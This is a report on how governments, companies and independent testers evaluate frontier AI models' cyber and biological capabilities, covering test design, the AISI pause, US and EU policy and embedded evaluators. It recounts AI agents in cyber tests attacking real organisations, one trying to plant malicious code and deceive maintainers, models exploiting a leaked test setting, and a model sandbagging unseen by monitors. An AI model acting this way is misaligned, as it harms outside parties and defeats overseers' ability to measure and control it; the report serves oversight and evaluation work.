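Testers can learn more from a saturated test by measuring the time and money each successful run takes. On Zero Energy, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took less than half the time and money that GPT-6 Astra's did, a difference their success rates do not show. METR (2026) argues that measures of ability need to account for spending when more spending brings higher scores. Dollar costs can mislead, though, because a price cut would look like an improvement in the model, so testers would need to report tokens and time as well.

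Harder tests leave more room for progress. On FrontierCyber, its benchmark of real products, Irregular compared two OpenAI models.

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite challenges can still measure progress, unless some of them have no solution. But both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty may not match how difficult the challenges are for models. If so, an Elite challenge might also be easier than expected.

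Live human defenders would make the tests more realistic, but they are expensive. GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy took about 43 hours each, so monitoring them would have taken roughly 500 hours. At an invented rate of $100 an hour for one analyst, that comes to $50,000, about ten times the cost of running the model. People also vary in skill and get tired, which makes results harder to compare. An AI defender would be cheaper, but testers would have to use the same version for years to keep results comparable. An open-weight model would suit this because no company can withdraw it.

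When testers replace a saturated test, they can preserve the trend by running some of the same models on both tests.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 6% |
| B | 50% | 20% |
| C | 80% | 50% |
| D | Not tested | 80% |

Switching to a harder test can hide progress. Model C scored 80 per cent on the old test and model D scored 80 per cent on the new one, so these two results alone would suggest that progress had stopped. But the results of models A, B and C show that the odds of success (successes divided by failures) are about four times as high on the old test as on the new one. D's odds on the new test are 4 to 1, so on the old test they would be about 16 to 1, a score of 94 per cent. Measured by odds, D has therefore improved on C by as much as C improved on B.

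The method requires models that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on both tests. Zero Energy's first published results do not link the two tests, because Sol failed every attempt and the Astra models solved the range in every completed run. Testers would need a model of intermediate ability or an easier version of the range. They would also need to keep the conditions the same, because AISI notes that international testing exercises have found that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

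### The AISI incident

In July 2026 AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, explains that in 10 of the runs AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions over four days, 17 by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

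In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers, one of whom rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they had not broken out of their test environment. AISI had also disabled the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs without it. AISI admitted that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough.

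It is unclear whether the agents understood that their targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent that reasoned the website it was using was probably real, but seems to have decided that the developers there were part of the test. If so, believing it was in a test may have made the agent more dangerous.

The incident also affected the measurements, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 per cent) included unsanctioned actions, but the true rate for agents working separately could be much lower. Success rates are also weaker evidence of ability if an early run helped later ones.

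Anthropic found four similar incidents in cyber tests built by one of its partners. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. By October Anthropic was restricting internet access in its internal evaluations, according to 1430 KASI's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October AISI announced that it had made the three changes it had promised before resuming them:

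- It had tightened its controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify for each evaluation.
- It had introduced monitoring of evaluations while they run. The July alert had come from general security monitoring, which could detect the problem only afterwards.
- It had reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments, so that containment does not depend on a model's good behaviour.

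This completed only the first phase of the security work. AISI resumed most of its evaluations, but some remained on hold and further improvements were still to come. In its August report, AISI had also promised to search past evaluations for similar behaviour and to arrange an independent review with METR, whose scope the two organisations had yet to settle.

In November the Australian government published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, for organisations that test AI agents' cyber abilities. It advises testers to limit what agents can reach and to rehearse emergency shutdowns, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

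### Offline tests and gaps in the record

Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but can also change the score, because the model can't look up the answer or use tools that a real attacker would have. AISI hopes to keep some of this realism through finer controls, such as allowing agents to reach only the resources they need.

The change also makes it harder to compare results from before and after the incident. A new model that does no better offline than its predecessor did online may still be more capable. AISI could measure the effect by rerunning some older models under the new restrictions.

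The pause came at a bad time for early warning, because during it OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches this threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. AISI was still doing some work on the model, and reported on 28 September that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models. But its Zero Energy results did not appear until December.

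Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September, so there were some public results for the model. But its tests differ from AISI's, so its results cannot simply replace the one missing from AISI's series.

The pause lasted about two months, during which time horizons would grow by about a third if they double every 4.7 months. Open-weight models have recently followed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, so a two-month delay in testing uses up 29 to 50 per cent of the time defenders have to prepare. AISI can complete its record later by testing the models it missed, if they are still available, but this would not restore the preparation time defenders lost.

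Politics can also interrupt the record of evaluations. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the US government had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, but had reversed that request by October 2026.

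## Which governments evaluate frontier models, and what do they publish?

Britain and the United States both test frontier models, but Britain publishes far more of its results. The European Union has the strongest legal power to test models but has made little public use of it. California and New York rely on developers to report on themselves.

| Body | How it gets models | Tests | Published results |
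|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Developers cooperate voluntarily | Frequent since 2023 | Many, often naming the model |
| CAISSI, formerly CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements with five developers | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Few since mid-2026 |
| Programme led by the NSA and other agencies (US) | Developers may offer up to 30 days' early access | Classified | None known |
| AI Office (EU) | Legal power to demand access | No public count | No regular series |
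| California, and New York from 2027 | No testing programme | None | Developers' own reports |

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK government set up AISI in November 2023 as part of its science department. AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its staff measure what models can do, study safeguards and advise policymakers. The institute cannot order a developer to change a model or delay a release.

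AISI has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom held senior posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its budget is about $80 million a year, judging by a comparison with its American counterpart in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The main difficulty in testing is finding people who can build good tests. Running GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times on the Zero Energy range cost roughly $2,000 in model fees, but the range took five months to build.

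AISI has repeated several measurements on successive models, including time horizons, performance on cyber ranges and how far open-weight models lag. Because it tests models from competing companies, its results are easier to compare than the companies' own. AISI can also check a company's judgement about its own model. According to Constantin, AISI found that the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

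The published record has gaps because AISI does not run every test on every model. AISI compared three OpenAI models in its Zero Energy post and said it expected to test frontier models from other laboratories later. Readers have to combine several publications to follow the trend, and some of AISI's earlier tests of open-weight models remain unpublished.

### Access that depends on goodwill

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. Developers face no legal penalty for refusing, but they have some reason to cooperate because AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities that they could then fix.

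This arrangement is fragile. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. One reason the official gave was that the developers were "American companies".

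Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, offering it only to a group of US organisations. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute. The White House dropped its request after 17 days. The Straits Times described the reversal as a sign that the Trump administration was softening towards international work on AI safety.

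The 17-day interruption equals 8 to 14 per cent of the four to seven months that open-weight models have recently taken to catch up. AISI resumed most of its cyber evaluations on 1 October, after its summer incident, but the White House did not lift its request until about 11 October. For about ten days, AISI could run most of its tests but could not count on receiving new American models.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the problem in November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee also notes that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction,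 so a legal right of access could be hard to enforce.

AISI can test an open-weight model without permission once the weights are published, and it can use many closed models as an ordinary customer. Neither option fully replaces early access, because attackers can also get the weights once they are public, and an ordinary customer cannot switch off a closed model's safeguards to measure its full ability.

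### From a test result to public advice

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, turns AISI's cyber findings into advice for organisations. NCSC staff reviewed the design of Zero Energy, so they understood the test before the results arrived. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, and both bodies published on 1 December, 18 days later. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer as a test.

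KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's judgement that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks. Companies that fell short of standards such as Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme of basic protections, were the most exposed. The NCSC thought defenders could probably detect such attacks, and said the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027.

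This goes beyond the test score in a useful way, because it tells organisations which of them are most at risk and roughly how long they have. The NCSC advised them to:

- disconnect systems from the internet unless they need to be there
- install patches on the remaining systems within hours rather than days, and watch those systems continuously
- replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor
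- protect accounts with passkeys or a second login step, keep tested backups and rehearse their response to an attack.

It also warned that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

The NCSC's advice to prioritise internet-facing systems does not follow from Zero Energy, where a router mistake let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The flaws that models have found in real software are better evidence for it. The NCSC acknowledged that its recommendations were not new, so the result mainly made familiar advice more urgent.

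Many organisations will find the advice hard to follow. Hospitals take 471 days on average to install a patch, and would have to do it within hours. The NCSC can warn hospitals of the danger, but it cannot supply the staff to replace old equipment.

An earlier NCSC warning gives some evidence that its advice can arrive in time. Around May 2026, NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* told organisations to get ready for a surge of patches to old software. By September, software makers had issued patches at record rates. The warning gave organisations up to four months to prepare, though there is no public measurement of how many did.

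AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces the two bodies' joint guidance on using AI to strengthen systems, investigate threats and automate the response to attacks. It does not measure how much defenders gain from each new generation of models.

AISI's findings also reach ministers. On 7 September the AI minister reported AISI's doubling time for cyber tasks to Parliament (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). At the end of November the Prime Minister's office published AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI warned in the letter that current methods for making AI safe had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems. On the day the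 letter came out, Burnham told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before.

British evaluation results therefore reach the public, Parliament and the prime minister within weeks. But nobody in government has publicly committed to a specific action if a model reaches a given score, and the Commons committee lists the lack of agreed risk thresholds among the gaps in British policy.

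### The American testing centre

At the start of 2026, the US government's main civilian tester of frontier models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five.

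By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied models with weakened safeguards or none, as they do for AISI. Specialists from across the government could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

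The count of 40 shows that the centre was active but little about trends, because one model can undergo several evaluations and NIST did not list which models the centre had tested or say whether it had repeated the same tests on each. The agreements also did not require anyone to publish. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for public transparency about testing.

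CAISI was also allocated only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British AISI's budget. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, a figure assumed here for illustration, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers or test networks.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It shifted the emphasis of American testing from the Commerce Department towards security agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the cyber security agency CISA were to lead the work. NIST's role was to be consulted. The order sets out a process with four steps:

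1. The agencies develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities and choose a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
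4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for new models.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release. For example, the government might receive a model on 1 March, trusted partners on 31 March and the public on 30 April. If open-weight models catch up four to seven months after the public release, the partners have five to eight months to find and repair flaws before then. A company outside the group that first hears of the capability on 30 April has four to seven months. How well everyone outside the group can prepare depends on how much the government and the developer choose to reveal.

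Because the tests are classified, developers cannot train their models on the questions and attackers cannot learn from them, but outsiders also cannot check the results or find out how close a model is to the threshold. The government can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require it to publish anything.

The order creates a threshold with an official decision attached, which Britain lacks. But crossing it leads only to an offer of cooperation, which the developer can decline. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could miss important models if large developers stayed out, if the agencies defined "covered" too narrowly or if 30 days proved too short. The order also relied on existing funds and left unclear which organisations would do the technical work.

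The threshold concerns cyber capabilities alone, so a model that could greatly help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground.

#### A clearinghouse for flaws

The order also told the Treasury and other agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry. The White House launched it in mid-July, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story that ChinaTechNews republished. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm any that are found and get patches to users in a sensible order.

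The new body deals with flaws, whereas the clearinghouse that O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed would share early information about capabilities. The new body could shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it, when defenders often fall behind, but it has no stated duty to pass on test scores.

The same CNBC story reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the latest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made for themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approved private companies' releases. But the Congressional Research Service says the administration once required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may therefore feel less free to refuse than the order's wording suggests.

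#### A framework that the public could not read

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). CBS News reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but had still not released it as of 10 September.

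By that date the United States had a formal testing process, but the public did not know its participants, threshold or results. Officials may have been receiving excellent warnings from it. Outsiders could not tell, and a bank or hospital could act on a warning only if an official chose to pass it on.

### Has the American centre stopped publishing?

In June, reports appeared that someone in the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked two senior White House officials in a letter to let CAISI resume publishing as far as possible. His office released the letter as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

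Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the two bodies to work together. He argued that published results help other researchers build better tests and help American businesses avoid unsafe products. His example of the latter was CAISI's published research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The letter is evidence that the reports had reached Congress, but Budd did not claim to have confirmed the instruction himself.

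In November the Associated Press reported that the government had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. It said the centre had no permanent leader and the head of NIST was filling in. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement had resigned after a few months.

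The AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

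Some work involving the centre did appear after June:

- In July, AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3.
- Also in July, NIST, the centre's parent, launched the AI Technology Evaluation, described in Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. It grades models in selected areas on data that NIST keeps to itself.
- In October Scale AI released DualChem, the chemistry questions it had developed with CAISSI.

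These publications fit the AP's account if the centre stopped issuing its own reports on particular models but kept working with other organisations. The Kimi K3 assessment was a joint project with a foreign government and covered a Chinese product. NIST's platform is a way of testing models, and a private company published the chemistry results. None of the three replaces regular reports by the centre on each new American model.

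A total ban on publication would have prevented the Kimi K3 assessment, which gave defenders useful information about how far attack capabilities had spread. But the public still lost the chance to compare American and British results for the most advanced closed models, where capabilities appear first. When AISI paused testing in the summer, there was no American series to fill the gap.

### The White House Accord

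On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to ABC News. On 9 October, the president's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

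Outside auditors could check such self-policing by confirming that a company ran the tests it describes and reported the results accurately. But audited results from different companies might still not be comparable. If one company tests with a budget of 2 million tokens and another with 50 million, both could pass their audits even though their scores could not be compared. Governments would also need to see the auditors' findings, and the public at least a summary, for an audit to serve as a warning to anyone outside the company.

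### The European Union

The EU has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Under its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by testing it as an attacker would, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. The act gives the Commission enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

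These powers suit investigations better than routine monitoring. The Commission can evaluate a model when the developer's documents do not establish whether the developer has obeyed the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. The act does not require the AI Office to give each new model the same test and publish the scores.

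Most of the AI Office's information will therefore come from developers. Most of the leading Western developers signed a code of practice in 2025, under which they send the office a report on each model's safety and security. Over time the office could build a detailed private record of several companies' models, although each company may have used different tests. The EU has a strong power to test models itself, but so far it appears to have published no series of its own results.

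### California and New York

Two American states instead require developers to disclose their own practices. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

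Developers also have to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without naming the companies. This could add to the limited public record of harm from AI, but the law's threshold is high. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The AI-run espionage campaign of September 2025 would probably have fallen below that threshold, as would most of the attacks that AI companies have reported since.

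New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state and creates an office to oversee them. Neither state has its own programme for testing models. The laws make it harder for companies to keep their assessments secret but let them choose the tests, so two developers can both comply and publish results that nobody can compare.

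### Other institutes and the international network

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies similar to AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Several of these bodies use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Shared software removes one source of differences between their scores, but testers would also need to use the same tasks, token budgets and safeguard settings for the scores to be comparable.

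Many of these institutes work through an international network that began meeting in November 2024 and includes the United States and the European Commission. The network has run joint testing exercises, mainly to find out why different testers get different results from the same model. One exercise in 2025 tested AI agents, including on cyber security. The network has no power to obtain models, so each member relies on its own agreements, its own laws or publicly available models.

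Smaller institutes could contribute to early warning without access to unreleased models. For example, an institute could run a fixed set of tests on every important open-weight model within a week of its release and publish the scores. The scores would show when a capability had become available to anyone with enough computing power, though not what the best closed models can do. Some national bodies have concentrated on guidance instead. In November, for example, the Australian government issued advice on containing AI agents during cyber tests.

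China's state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which proposed the contest between attacking and defending agents, has published risk evaluations of Chinese and foreign models that include cyberattack skills. It is a research laboratory and, unlike the NCSC, does not issue official warnings. Its work matters to defenders elsewhere because Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models. Testing these models in China before release could give warning while the developer can still withhold the weights.

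## What do companies, independent testers and universities contribute?

Governments usually get an unreleased model from its developer, which has often tested it already. Companies therefore tend to see new attack capabilities first. They publish some of what they find in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Outside testers check parts of this work, and a few organisations compare models from many companies.

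### How a company rates its own model

A developer's safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities the developer watches for and the levels at which it will strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber security in February 2026, and it gave the GPT-5.6 models the same rating. A model is Critical if it can write working zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when told only the general goal.

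OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The company rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical, in a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The best public evidence for Astra's rating came two weeks later, when AISI reported that the model had solved the Zero Energy range.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive the rating, in September, and its case shows how OpenAI applies the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which its experts gave the model a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had broken into a web browser, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control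 of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI's automated tests supported the same conclusion. Astra succeeded at 10 of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses internally, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at one. Astra also scored much higher than Sol on Irregular's FrontierCyber.

This evidence does not quite match the wording of the threshold. One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI had to judge whether the model could repeat its successes elsewhere. Leaning towards the higher rating is sensible in an early-warning system, but another company could have concluded from the same results that its model did not meet the threshold.

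#### What the rating changed

OpenAI gave the first public warning on 7 August, before the rating. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The announcement came 27 days before the model's release and almost four months before AISI published its Zero Energy results.

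OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It encrypted stored copies of the model, monitored all the model's work inside the company and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. In tests with prompts designed to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model's training did not make it refuse the rest, the company also relied on separate filters and monitoring.

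OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September despite the Critical rating, but at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work, with more defenders to follow. On 5 November it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find flaws and develop fixes, and offered it to trusted defenders. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The company had found that this model was easier to trick into answering forbidden requests than its predecessor, and adjusted when it refuses.

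The framework has no matching level for defence. If a model suddenly became able to repair most of the flaws it found, that ability would not cross any threshold, although hospitals and software makers would want to know.

### Why system cards do not form a time series

Readers cannot draw a reliable trend from several years of OpenAI's system cards because the tests and scoring change. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired its internal hacking puzzles and a second benchmark because models had saturated both, and replaced a third test with newer ones. It changed how it scored ExploitBench, which raised the scores slightly. It also replaced the program that marks another benchmark after finding that the public version made too many mistakes. Each change probably improved the tests, but it also made the results harder to compare with those in earlier cards.

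OpenAI partly solves this problem by reporting the previous model's results on the new tests. A series of these comparisons could show a trend if each test left room for the next model to improve. On a reverse-engineering test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7 per cent of the challenges within four attempts and Astra solved 99.2 per cent. The next model can improve on Astra by less than one percentage point, so this test can't show whether the trend continues. OpenAI may also have tested a later version of the older model than the one it first released.

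OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts and then set provisional numerical thresholds for Critical capability in biology. In one test, a model predicts how changes to a protein will affect its function. The threshold is a score of 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40, up from 0.30 for Sol. Numerical thresholds are useful for early warning because they show how far models are from the danger level. At the same rate of improvement, a model would reach this threshold in two more generations. But a version of Astra without safeguards scored only 0.35, so much of the apparent gain may be chance.

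This test replaced a flawed one, in which models had to pick out which of five designed proteins would bind to a target without being told how many would. Some unfinished versions of Astra worked out that only one would, because the testers had left "single_true" in the name of a setting.

Comparing companies is harder still, even where their thresholds are similar. OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between helping a person with little expertise make a known biological weapon and helping experts develop a new one. But OpenAI measures progress towards the second with prediction tasks like the protein test, while Anthropic relies on graders' opinions of plans that experts made with its model. The results therefore don't show whose model is closer to the threshold.

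### What companies tell one another

Companies also exchange warnings in private. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association headed by Chris Meserole, announced that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. The members, which also fund the forum, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse or steal models, and new capabilities that could endanger public safety or national security.

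Such an exchange can be faster than publication. If one company finds a prompt that defeats its safeguards, it can warn its competitors before criminals try it on their models. News of a capability is more sensitive, because it may reveal how good an unreleased product is. Companies may share such news under the agreement, but outsiders cannot tell how often they do or how long they wait.

The forum publishes general technical reports but not the warnings its members exchange. The original signatories did not include xAI or the Chinese companies that make the leading open-weight models.

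### Outside testers and who pays them

Developers often hire or invite specialists to test a model before its release. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no clear jump in the model's biological capabilities, but it also found that an early version with the external filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request.

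In this case, outside testing led OpenAI to fix a fault before the public could use the model. The public learned about it on 2 December, 15 days after the release. The delay mattered little because OpenAI had already fixed the fault, but it would have mattered if the testers had found a new capability that others needed to prepare for.

Irregular, a private company, tests models for several leading developers and has AI developers among its customers. In September 2025 it announced raising $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result.

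Irregular still has a reason to keep its customers happy, because a developer can hire another firm to test its next model. Which result a developer would prefer is less clear, since a high attack score may force it to add costly safeguards but also advertises the model to security companies. There appears to be no public evidence that payment has changed Irregular's findings. The more definite problem for early warning is that customers decide which models Irregular can test before release and when, so gaps in the record may reflect customers' interests.

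METR takes donations and does not charge companies for its evaluations, but companies can still restrict what it publishes. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its staff worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post before publication.

### Testers inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing only the finished model is not enough, because some dangers arise during training or while a company's own staff are using a model. Apollo's example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents compromised another organisation's systems during a cyber evaluation. A test of the final version shortly before release would have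 come too late to prevent it.

Inside access may also help testers catch sandbagging, which is when a model does badly in evaluations on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. An outsider who sees only the final scores is even less likely to detect it.

#### Anthropic's terms

Since October, six METR employees have worked at Anthropic with access similar to that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture,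 have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The first results, published on 5 November, concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what it showed.

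METR also used its access to question one of Anthropic's judgements. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for models that can automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A company that decides alone whether its models have crossed its threshold can miss a crossing or explain it away. An outsider who has seen the same private data can point this out, although this review appeared almost four months after the date it assessed.

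#### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control, both during training and when used inside the company. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on the work. Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

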